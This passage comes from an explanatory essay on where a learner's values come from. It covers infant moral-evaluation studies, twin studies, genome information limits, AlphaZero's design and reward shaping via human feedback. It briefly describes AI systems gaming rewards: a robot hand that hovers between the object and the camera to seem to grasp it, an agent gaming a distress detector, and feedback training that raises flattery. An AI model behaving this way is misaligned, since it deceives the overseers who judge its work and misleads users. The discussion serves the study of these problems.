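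*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues in the ManyBabies project, reports a later, much larger test in which 37 laboratories on five continents used the same filmed show. The laboratories tested 1,018 babies and kept 567 in the analysis, all between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Among babies who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Among those who saw the shapes push a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

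Researchers then pooled all the published and unpublished studies they could find, with 181 results from 4,036 babies and toddlers. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* estimates that 64 per cent prefer the character who helps, comforts or shares fairly. This is hard to reconcile with the ManyBabies result. If 64 per cent of babies preferred the helper in that show, the chance of a result as low as 49 per cent from about 300 babies would be less than one in a million. Perhaps films work less well than live puppets, and the pooled results do differ between the two. The average may also be too high. The larger studies found smaller effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to be missing from the pool, although the researchers found no statistical sign of this.

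Geraci and colleagues tested five-day-old babies, who had had even less time to learn. Each baby saw two silent films side by side for up to two minutes in total. In the friendly film, one grey ball approached another or pushed it up a slope it appeared to be trying to climb. In the unfriendly film, the ball moved away from the other or pushed it down. Control films showed the same approaches and pushes, but the other ball never moved by itself.

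| What the babies saw | Time on friendly film | Time on unfriendly film | Babies who looked longer at the friendly film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless second ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless second ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

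The results are striking, and the researchers registered their plan for the repeat in advance. But the groups are about as small as those of 2007, and the team could not repeat the control films because the lead researcher was moving to another university. Babies may also look at something without approving of it. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that babies may prefer characters who match what another character is doing, which would be a social preference but not a moral one. If the finding is repeated in a study as large as ManyBabies, it will be good evidence for an innate bias in what babies attend to, but it would take much more to show that they are born with a moral judgement.

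### Learning the rules from other people

Mikhail's argument depends on children having too little evidence to learn moral distinctions. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks they have enough, if they also notice which examples they don't hear. Suppose a child is deciding between two rules. The narrow rule forbids breaking things and covers ten kinds of act. The wide rule also forbids letting things get broken, which adds ten kinds of failure to act. If parents pick examples at random from everything they forbid, the chance of picking any particular kind of act is 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one, so each example of an act doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. After seven in a row, the odds have grown 128-fold (2⁷), even though nobody has told the child that letting something happen differs from doing it. Nichols and his colleagues found that parents' recorded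 remarks about what not to do nearly always concern acts, and that adults who learn invented rules from examples generalise in roughly this way.

The same arithmetic can also lead a child to a bad rule. Parents can scold only the thefts they find out about. A child who treats scoldings as a random sample of everything forbidden will conclude that taking things is wrong only when someone is watching, because that rule covers fewer cases than a rule against taking things at all. A cleverer child will realise that unnoticed thefts are never scolded, so the scoldings favour neither rule and the child must choose between them on some other basis. Conversation can help, since adults condemn unseen thefts in stories and gossip. The child learns from this what the rule is, but still needs a reason to care about it.

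Alexander and Yudkowsky argued over this case. Alexander suggested that a five-year-old's brain might try out both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so under either rule the child is punished whenever they steal. The child settles on "never steal" and keeps that rule even after getting older and better at hiding things. On this account, honesty is partly a by-product of being young and incompetent. Yudkowsky answered that people have many built-in responses to cheating and being caught. He cited the failed attempt to create a New Soviet Man and the Wason puzzle, but both are weak evidence. He also allowed that humans arguably have an imperfect "unless I get caught" clause, which would explain why children test what they can get away with.

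Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, goes further than Nichols. She argues that children learn even the mental skills for handling rules from other people, just as they learn to read. Literate adults all have a patch of brain, in roughly the same place, that responds to written words, yet writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for it. Heyes thinks that complying with norms depends at first on ordinary learning from reward and punishment, which people share with many animals, and that explicit thinking about what one ought to do develops later, through conversations about rules and reasons. She allows for genetic differences between humans and other apes, such as greater tolerance of company and more attention to faces and voices. Her account explains why moral codes vary so much. The comparison with reading is imperfect, though, because every known society has had norms,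 while some have had no writing.

The philosopher Railton argues that to learn anything, a baby has to rely on its eyes and memory before it has any evidence that they are reliable, because it needs them to gather that evidence. He calls this default trust a kind of prior, which experience then corrects. A baby also has to trust people by default. If it refused to rely on anyone until they had proved trustworthy, it would cut itself off from the experiences that would tell it whom to trust.

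Railton thinks ethical sensitivity grows out of this general learning. A baby who wants to predict the people around it has to represent their aims as well as its own, and to tell accidents from deliberate acts. Moral judgement requires the same knowledge. In the second year, toddlers help strangers finish tasks without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures object to an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, which is evidence against the view that morality is just obedience to parents. Railton also cites brain scans in which moral judgement mostly involves a network that people also use for remembering, imagining the future and working out what others think. He treats this as evidence against a separate moral module, but warns that it is too early for a definite picture. A shared network could still contain specialised circuits too small for a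 scanner to pick out.

Railton needs to explain why an infant who can predict other people would also give weight to their interests. He appeals to what he calls default cooperativeness, a readiness to help and reciprocate that he traces back to the first weeks of life. That is plausible, but this readiness is an innate motive, or something very close to one. So although Railton rejects innate modules, the infant he describes is far from a blank slate.

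### What fits in a genome

Some people hope to settle how much is innate by measuring how much information genes can carry. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the wiring of the brain. Suppose the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

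Zador argues that genes contain compact rules for growing a brain, and that these rules produce a great deal of innate behaviour. He points out that a foal walks within hours of birth, long before it could have learned to by trial and error.

In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky gave a much smaller estimate of 7.5 megabytes, supposing that 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain's wiring. That is about 60 million bits for 100 trillion connections, or one bit for every 1.7 million of them. But it is also about as much text as a dozen novels, which could hold a very detailed moral code. The estimate therefore rules out genes specifying each connection, but it doesn't rule out innate moral content. It would also be odd for evolution to leave so much of the genome as junk if storage space were the main constraint.

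An AI safety researcher made a better argument in 2022, based on where concepts form in the brain. The researcher compared genes to engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The engineers know that the trained network will contain some concept of a tree, but before training they can't tell which weights will encode it, so they can't write a program that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. If the outer layers of a baby's brain start out more or less random, genes have the same limitation. They can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death or about cheating on a partner, because those concepts don't exist yet and will end up in slightly different places in different people. But the nerves from the eye arrive in a predictable place, so genes could specify a crude detector for baby faces that triggers pleasure. Most human values would then have to come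 from simple rewards of this kind, combined with a lot of learning.

Concepts may end up in much the same place in everyone's brain, in which case genes could find them. A reasonable reply, though not a proof, is that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains are organised very differently. The researcher at first gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought. By October 2024 he had raised it to 30 per cent, after he and several colleagues found a way to confine what a neural network learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network.

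Genes may also not need to find a concept to make use of it. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky gives the example of a brain that predicts what other people will do by entering a special mode in which it pretends to be them. When it imagines someone dropping a rock on their foot, it already produces something like the feeling of being hit by the rock. Evolution then only has to let that feeling affect behaviour outside the simulation. Yudkowsky describes this as laying "extremely simple circuits" on top of a lot of earlier machinery.

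Yudkowsky also thinks the specifically moral part of the machinery may be small, but he thinks it is more particular than the learning theorists do. In his view humans have a "prespecified parts list" from which upbringing can assemble a decent character, and a different evolutionary history would have produced different parts. Our ancestors dealt with one another repeatedly, with imperfect knowledge of reputations, in an arms race between deceivers and people trying to detect them that neither side won. When Alexander asked how genes build a concern for other people's pain, Yudkowsky said that nobody could yet explain it, so his parts list is as much a conjecture as the theory that a few rewards are enough.

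### Twins and upbringing

If childhood punishments fixed people's ethics for life, adults raised in different homes should differ accordingly. Twin studies give some evidence about this. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the usual explanation is genetic. The simplest method estimates heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, by doubling the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. Subtracting heritability from the identical-twin correlation gives the proportion due to growing up in the same home.

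For personality, the correlations are typically around 0.5 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, and the estimated effect of the shared environment is zero. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed 41 per cent of the differences between people to genes and 16 per cent to the shared environment, whose effect was smaller among adults than among children. The remaining 43 per cent covers everything else, including friends, accidents, measurement errors, and anything parents do that affects one child and not the other.

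These figures are evidence against the idea that parents can shape a child however they like. One explanation is that the most important rewards arise inside the child's own head. A parent can withhold dessert now and then, but a child who enjoys defiance can enjoy defiant thoughts a hundred times a day without anyone noticing. The child also keeps learning from whatever feels rewarding when the parents are no longer around. If this explanation is right, Alexander's five-year-old would be unlikely to stay honest merely because he once got caught.

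But the figures apply only to the range of homes in the studies. Hardly any of the twins grew up without affection or conversation. Children who spent more than about six months in Romania's orphanages in the 1980s often still had social difficulties as adults, even after years with adoptive families in Britain. The twins in a typical study also share a country and a period, so the method can't detect the effect of culture. Vikings and modern Norwegians would disagree about plundering monasteries, for example, but twin studies within either society would not detect the cultural cause of that difference. The findings are therefore compatible with Heyes's account.

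Heritability also doesn't measure how much innate structure people have in common. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one through an accident or illness. If everyone had the same genes, the heritability of every trait would be zero, even though genes would still build everyone's brain. The third premise is about the structure that all children share, which twin studies can't measure because they compare children who all have it.

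### How much machinery a child needs

Tooby and Cosmides's view requires the most machinery, a large collection of specialised mechanisms that each contain information about one kind of problem. If they are right, an AI would lack many separate mechanisms. Mikhail's view requires less. He thinks children are born with concepts such as intention, means and harm, and a few rules for combining them, which together would take up a small part of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. Nichols thinks the concepts are enough, as long as the child can weigh the evidence for different rules and has some motive to follow the one it settles on.

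Railton thinks children start with curiosity, trust and a willingness to cooperate. Heyes thinks they start with even less, mostly learning processes that other animals also have, along with a friendlier temperament and more interest in people. The evidence fits these smaller estimates better. Newborns plainly attend to people, and toddlers help without being rewarded, but the most famous evidence that babies judge others morally did not hold up when 37 laboratories tried to reproduce it. Even a small mechanism can still be hard to find, though. Nobody can yet specify the brain circuits that make a toddler hand back a pen that a stranger has dropped.

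## Where a learner's goals come from

Children get their starting structure from evolution. According to the fourth premise of the blank-slate objection, an AI lacks such structure unless something puts it there. Many AI researchers would answer that an AI can acquire it from experience, and that building it in by hand is usually a waste of effort. They have good evidence for this in the case of abilities, but it is less clear whether a learner can also learn from experience what to use its abilities for.

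### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this answer in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and try to improve their methods by adding what they know about the subject. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a method that searches or learns on a larger scale overtakes theirs.

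In 1997, for example, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. He advises against carefully designed prejudices like those of McCarthy's robot child.

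The essay is Sutton's interpretation of history, based on cases he chose, and he acknowledges that modern vision networks still rely on convolution, a built-in assumption. Still, the pattern is a warning to anyone who hopes to write down the structure of human values by hand. It has less to do with where goals come from, because in each of his examples people already agreed on what counted as success and didn't expect the system to work that out for itself. A chess program succeeds if it gives checkmate, and a speech recogniser if it writes down the words the speaker said.

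### What DeepMind supplied to AlphaZero

The best evidence for Sutton's view is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with random weights and trained only by playing against itself, without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this learning as "tabula rasa", Latin for "blank slate".

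AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The more often it explores a move, the more likely it is to play it. When the game ends, the program scores the result, z, as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

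(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here π is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum covers all the moves. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the prediction for similar positions. If 80 per cent of the search went to one move and 20 per cent to another, but the network had rated them equally likely, the second term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the search. The search improves on the network's initial probabilities, and training moves the network closer to the search's results, which makes the next search better.

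AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It trained for nine hours in total, playing 44 million games against itself, and discovered the 12 openings most popular with human players. It then played Stockfish 100 times without losing, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

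In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argued that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. He treats a system's abilities as the product of experience and of built-in procedures, representations, and knowledge. DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search rather than having the program learn it. They also gave it the rules of each game and a network whose shape matched the board. In Marcus's view, AlphaZero is more tied to particular built-in structure than people are, because people are not born knowing the size of a Go board.

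Silver and colleagues list most of these contributions themselves, so the facts are hardly in dispute. The program used the rules to simulate games, recognise when a game was over and score it. Its learning was also narrow. The same design worked for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Some of the help was unnecessary, though. Marcus mentions that AlphaGo Zero, the previous program, exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use this fact, and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The programs differed in other ways, so the match doesn't show that using symmetry is useless. Convolution also suits chess less well than Go, because pawns move only forwards and a queen can cross the whole board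 in one move, yet AlphaZero learned chess very well. When the researchers replaced AlphaZero's structured description of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the result was almost identical.

Marcus also compared AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier Atari video game program, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He speculated that DeepMind had tried this program on Go, failed and not reported it. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, weakens his case about rules. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, searched using those predictions instead of the rules, and matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi.

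| Program | Human games supplied | Rules supplied for planning | Tree search supplied | Measure of success supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2015) | No | No | No | The score on the screen |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Win or loss |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Yes | Yes | Win, draw or loss |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | Yes | The score or the result |

DeepMind built programs that learned without human games, planned without the rules, or played simple video games without tree search, but all of them used a measure of success.

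### Why experience does not supply the measure of success

A learner can check its beliefs about the world against what happens next. If it expects a dropped glass to bounce and the glass shatters, it learns something about how glass behaves, but not whether broken glass is bad.

Suppose a programmer reverses the signs, so that AlphaZero scores 1 for a loss and −1 for a win. The same network, search and updating rule would produce an expert at losing, and nothing in 44 million games would reveal a mistake. What it learned about how the pieces move would still be correct. A learner needs structure for understanding the world, which it may be able to get from experience, and a definition of success, which has to come from outside the learning.

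A learner can still acquire new goals. In temporal difference learning, a method Sutton helped to invent, the program learns to predict how well things will turn out, and any rise in the prediction acts as an immediate reward. If taking a knight in chess raises the expected result from 0.1 to 0.4, the rise of 0.3 reinforces the capture long before the game ends. A program that starts with only a score for winning can therefore come to value knights, open lines and a safe king. These values derive from the score for winning and would change if it did. A program could also choose a new reward function, but it would need a standard for choosing, and that standard would also have to come from somewhere.

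Evolution can give a learner goals from outside its learning, without a designer. Some people object that evolution is a kind of learning over a longer period, so nothing comes from outside. Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies he has heard, because it stretches the word "learning" so far that rock formations might count as a product of it. Even if we accept the objection, evolution has its own criterion, roughly how many descendants an animal leaves, and no animal learned that criterion during its life.

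In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general, human-level learner should be. Sutton answered that the reward function is "arbitrary". In chess, he said, the reward is for winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He would add a reward for better understanding one's surroundings.

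The word "arbitrary" is accurate, since the same learning methods work with almost any reward. The methods therefore leave the choice of goals open, as we would expect from the fourth premise. A reward for understanding doesn't settle that choice, because an agent could satisfy its curiosity about people by experimenting on them.

Later in the interview, Patel compared AI systems to children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, he said, but they do try to give them good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Sutton accepted that teaching general principles made sense and added that change should be voluntary, but he expected each generation's values to seem strange to its parents. Neither discussed why an agent would adopt the values it is taught. An agent rewarded only for winning at chess could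 learn a lot about honesty from a teacher but would have no reason to be honest except when it helped the agent win.

### Imitation as a substitute for evolution

Most of the interview concerned a different question, whether language models are a good starting point. Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a useful prior, because it then gets some answers right and can improve through experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that a language model has no goal and therefore no right thing to say. Patel proposed that its goal is to predict the next token. Sutton said this is not a real goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them.

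Sutton also denied that children learn mainly by imitation. He pointed out that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, where people have to copy their elders because nobody could reason out every step of making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely. Sutton accepted this, but thought such copying was a small addition to trial and error.

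Patel made a better case afterwards in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that imitation can help a model learn from real success and failure later, even if imitation alone provides neither. Companies had trained models by reinforcement to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought this would have been impossible from scratch. If a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens picks at random, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. Patel conceded that AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, was better than AlphaGo, which began with them. But AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games hadn't ruined it.

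Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, ran into this difficulty himself. In another of Patel's interviews, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled working on Universe, an OpenAI project, where he helped build an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent started without a language model, pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and received rewards too rarely to learn. Researchers later made progress by building such agents on top of language models.

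In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) also rejected the two usual examples of successful learning from scratch. He thinks Go is too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world, and that animals do not start from scratch. Like Zador's foal, a newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is really maturation. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they avoid starting from nothing by pretraining on a vast amount of text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution."

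When Patel interviewed Karpathy, Patel objected to the comparison between pretraining and evolution. He argued that the genome is too small to list the connections in a brain, so evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the point was subtle. He said that pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He thought the facts might even hinder the model, and wanted researchers to find a "cognitive core" that keeps the procedures but loses much of the memory.

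Karpathy's comparison works better for abilities than for motives. Evolution gave the newborn zebra an inclination to stay close to its mother as well as the ability to run. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists drives that natural selection has given animals, including self-preservation, status, fear, disgust and attachment to others. Language models face different pressures. Training first rewards them for imitating human text, then for completing tasks, and companies increasingly select the versions that users rate highly or come back to. Karpathy expects this to produce an urge to guess what the task-setter is looking for and a craving for the average user's approval. These predictions are informal, but they illustrate how training can supply goals that nobody would have specified.

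So Sutton's argument about knowledge is weaker than his argument about goals. A network that has learned how people write does have a useful prior about which actions will succeed, once something else has defined success.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was more conciliatory, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and had been enemies only in practice. He now counted language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They had shown what computing on a huge scale could do, but he expected their dependence on human text to hold them back eventually. His main complaint was that their weights stop changing once people use them.

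Sutton and Javed described how their agents might keep learning without overwriting what they already know, for instance by giving each weight its own rate of change. They did not say what should count as success for such an agent. That question would be more pressing than for a model with fixed weights, because a mistaken reward would keep shaping the agent for as long as it ran. In a related warning, Sutton had told Patel that if digital minds one day learn by absorbing knowledge directly from other agents, that knowledge could contain "hidden goals" that would change the mind that took it in.

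### Proposals to build in drives

If goals have to come from outside the learning, one possibility is to give AI systems instincts like those people have. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said AI systems would need something like maternal instincts, because a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he did not know how to do this technically. Hibbard had also taken a mother's love as his model in 2001, and described a way to train it.

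The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference, arguing that AI should protect people's dignity and their control over their own lives. Dignity and control are hard to reconcile with being in an infant's position. Maternal care is also selective. A mother's hormones and her baby's cries and smell help to trigger it, and it usually favours her own young over other animals.

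Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, remarked that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of one he had been advocating for years. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an agent with a model of the world, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores them. The agent carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost module is hard-wired and unchangeable, like an animal's pain or hunger. The other part learns to predict future hard-wired costs so that the agent can act early to avoid them. If a household robot is holding a knife and its model predicts that turning quickly would injure someone, the cost module gives that movement a high cost and the robot chooses another.

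In a 2017 debate, Marcus showed LeCun a list of ten things that an AI might need to have built in, including representations of objects and of causality, and LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. That position is consistent with LeCun's proposal above if a machine can learn how the world works but cannot learn its goals.

LeCun's paper specifies in some detail how the parts connect, but leaves the contents of the hard-wired cost largely open. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, objected in 2023 that this leaves the main problem unsolved. Engineers can easily write a cost for a low battery, because the robot has a sensor for it. But no sensor detects that someone feels humiliated, and engineers can't wire a cost to a concept the agent hasn't learned yet. Perhaps genes can't either. An engineer could train a separate detector of human distress and attach the cost to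 that, but this would bring back Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that a powerful machine might find ways to make the detector register less distress without helping anyone.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that an AI start with a rough model of the values people share with other mammals and refine it by observing people. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part they draw on the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The AI might then study the whole of human literature and cinema, and gradually work out the more complicated things people care about. Sarma and Hay expect it to need fewer examples than a system without this start,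 and so to make fewer harmful mistakes while learning, such as a household robot cooking the family pet because it is nutritious.

A prior of this kind would help an AI infer values from behaviour. If the AI assumes that mammals generally like food and company and dislike pain, it has a reason to reject the theory that someone hates everything she chooses. This assumption is normative but fairly safe. Sarma and Hay describe the brain regions behind each emotional system, but they give no mathematical form for the prior and leave the details of how to use it to later work.

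They also treat the mammalian systems sometimes as the AI's first guess about what people want and sometimes as the AI's own goal structure. The first gives the AI knowledge of human values, but only the second would make it hold any of them. A robot that expects people to feel rage when insulted will be more tactful, whereas one that feels rage itself may be dangerous.

Byrnes has worked on the most detailed of these proposals, which is to find out how human social instincts work and then build something similar. He thinks most of the brain, including the cortex, learns its contents from scratch within a lifetime, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that reward and punish. He therefore has to explain how a fixed circuit could respond to a thought such as "my friend is in pain", which depends on learned concepts.

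He answered in a 2024 sketch that part of the brain learns to predict the innate circuits' reactions. Suppose a girl burns her finger. Her innate circuits react to the pain, and the predictor learns which thoughts go with that reaction. Later she sees her friend touch a hot stove, and the thought is similar enough to set off the predictor. Her innate circuits then receive a sign of pain, although she is unhurt, and another signal that she is thinking about a person. That combination can trigger its own reward or punishment. The genes don't have to specify which thoughts represent a friend's pain, because the predictor learns the connection. Yudkowsky's account of empathy, in which a brain predicts others by pretending to be them, relies on a similar mechanism.

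Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. Neuroscientists have not traced the whole circuit in a human brain, and nobody has turned it into a reward function that reliably makes an AI kind. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides would dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch. Even if Byrnes is right, similar circuits seem to produce both sympathy for a friend and pleasure at an enemy's suffering, so an engineer would have to find out what determines which one a person feels. Sympathy also gives people an incentive to look away. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a beggar escapes an unpleasant feeling without helping anyone, and an AI with the same reward might learn to do the same.

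Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about installing human responses in a machine applies to all these plans, to the extent that they copy human emotions. Those responses depend on circumstances, and the mechanism that returns kindness for kindness may be hard to separate from the one that responds to contempt with resentment. An AI would also be in circumstances that no human ancestor faced. Companies would copy it, order it about all day and eventually replace it, and strangers would insult it for fun. Nobody knows which responses this treatment would trigger in emotional mechanisms that evolved among small groups of people.

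Leaving out the dangerous emotions may not be simple either. In the scheme that Sarma and Hay adopt, panic and grief drive young animals towards others, and this contact stimulates the care system and leads to affection. An engineer who removed panic and grief to make the machine safer might also prevent it from becoming attached to anyone.

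## What human feedback does to a network trained on human text

Today's AI models have no hand-built instincts of this kind. Their starting structure comes from pretraining, which Karpathy compares to a crude evolution. Researchers can test how much that structure matters once human feedback begins by giving the same feedback to networks pretrained on different text and checking whether they end up alike.

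### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Researchers first got human feedback to work on difficult tasks with networks that had not been trained on text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. People picked the clip that came closer to what the task required, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices, on the assumption that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The agent learned by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, while people kept judging new clips as its behaviour changed.

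The agent began with random weights, and the researchers made sure it could learn the goal only from feedback. They hid the score in the Atari games. Episodes in the robot simulations normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they made every episode the same length.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as agents trained on the true reward |
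| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but the agent never got past the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned with less than an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

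The agent learned what to aim for from those 900 comparisons, which conveyed at most 900 bits, and learned to perform the backflip through about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. So a network with no pretraining can learn a goal from people who haven't spelled it out in detail.

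But both the goals and the feedback had to be simple. A backflip is visible in a short clip, and anyone can recognise one. When people couldn't see clearly what was happening, the method rewarded appearances. One robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. In another test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on forever.

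Human feedback can't teach conversation to a language model that starts from random weights, because the model would practically never produce a sentence for people to judge. A pretrained model can give two sensible replies from the start, so people can judge which is more helpful or more honest.

### How feedback changes the odds

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what this training aims to produce:

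π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is a request and y is a possible reply. The model gives this reply with probability π_base(y|x) before feedback and π(y|x) afterwards. The reward model's score for the reply is r(x, y), and β determines how strongly training follows the scores. Since exp(β · r) means e raised to the power β × r, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by e^β. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide each weight by the total to get probabilities.

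The earlier model appears in the formula because engineers penalise the new model for departing from it, partly to stop the new model from producing odd text that the reward model overrates. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus this penalty. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π_base) over the new model's replies.

Suppose a woman shows a model a bad poem she wrote and asks for its opinion. A kind reply gently explains what doesn't work, a flattering one calls the poem wonderful, and a curt one calls it bad. At first, the model gives the kind reply 1 per cent of the time, the flattering one 60 per cent and the curt one 39 per cent. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

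| Reply | Before feedback | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | After, at β = 1 | Weight at β = 5 | After, at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 1% | 2 | 0.01 × e² = 0.07 | 3.5% | 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220.3 | 71.1% |
| Flattering | 60% | 1 | 0.60 × e = 1.63 | 77.9% | 0.60 × e⁵ = 89.0 | 28.8% |
| Curt | 39% | 0 | 0.39 | 18.6% | 0.39 | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the feedback makes flattery more common, even though the kind reply has the highest score. A model that always gave the kind reply would score 2 points but lose ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, as a penalty for moving so far from where it started. At β = 5 the penalty is a fifth as large, about 0.9, so the move is worth making. The kind reply becomes more common than the flattering one once e^β exceeds 60, at a β of about 4.1.

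A reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Language models give almost any string of tokens a tiny probability, but that may not help much. If the kind reply had started at one in a billion, feedback at β = 5 would have raised it only to about one in four million. If two replies have the same reward, feedback doesn't change the odds between them, so those odds still come from the earlier training.

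### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, and training only approximates it. A very rare reply, for example, may never come up in training and so never be rewarded. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) examined this on mathematical problems by applying reinforcement learning to networks at different points in their pretraining. In general, the more problems a network could already solve in a given number of attempts, the more it solved after reinforcement learning.

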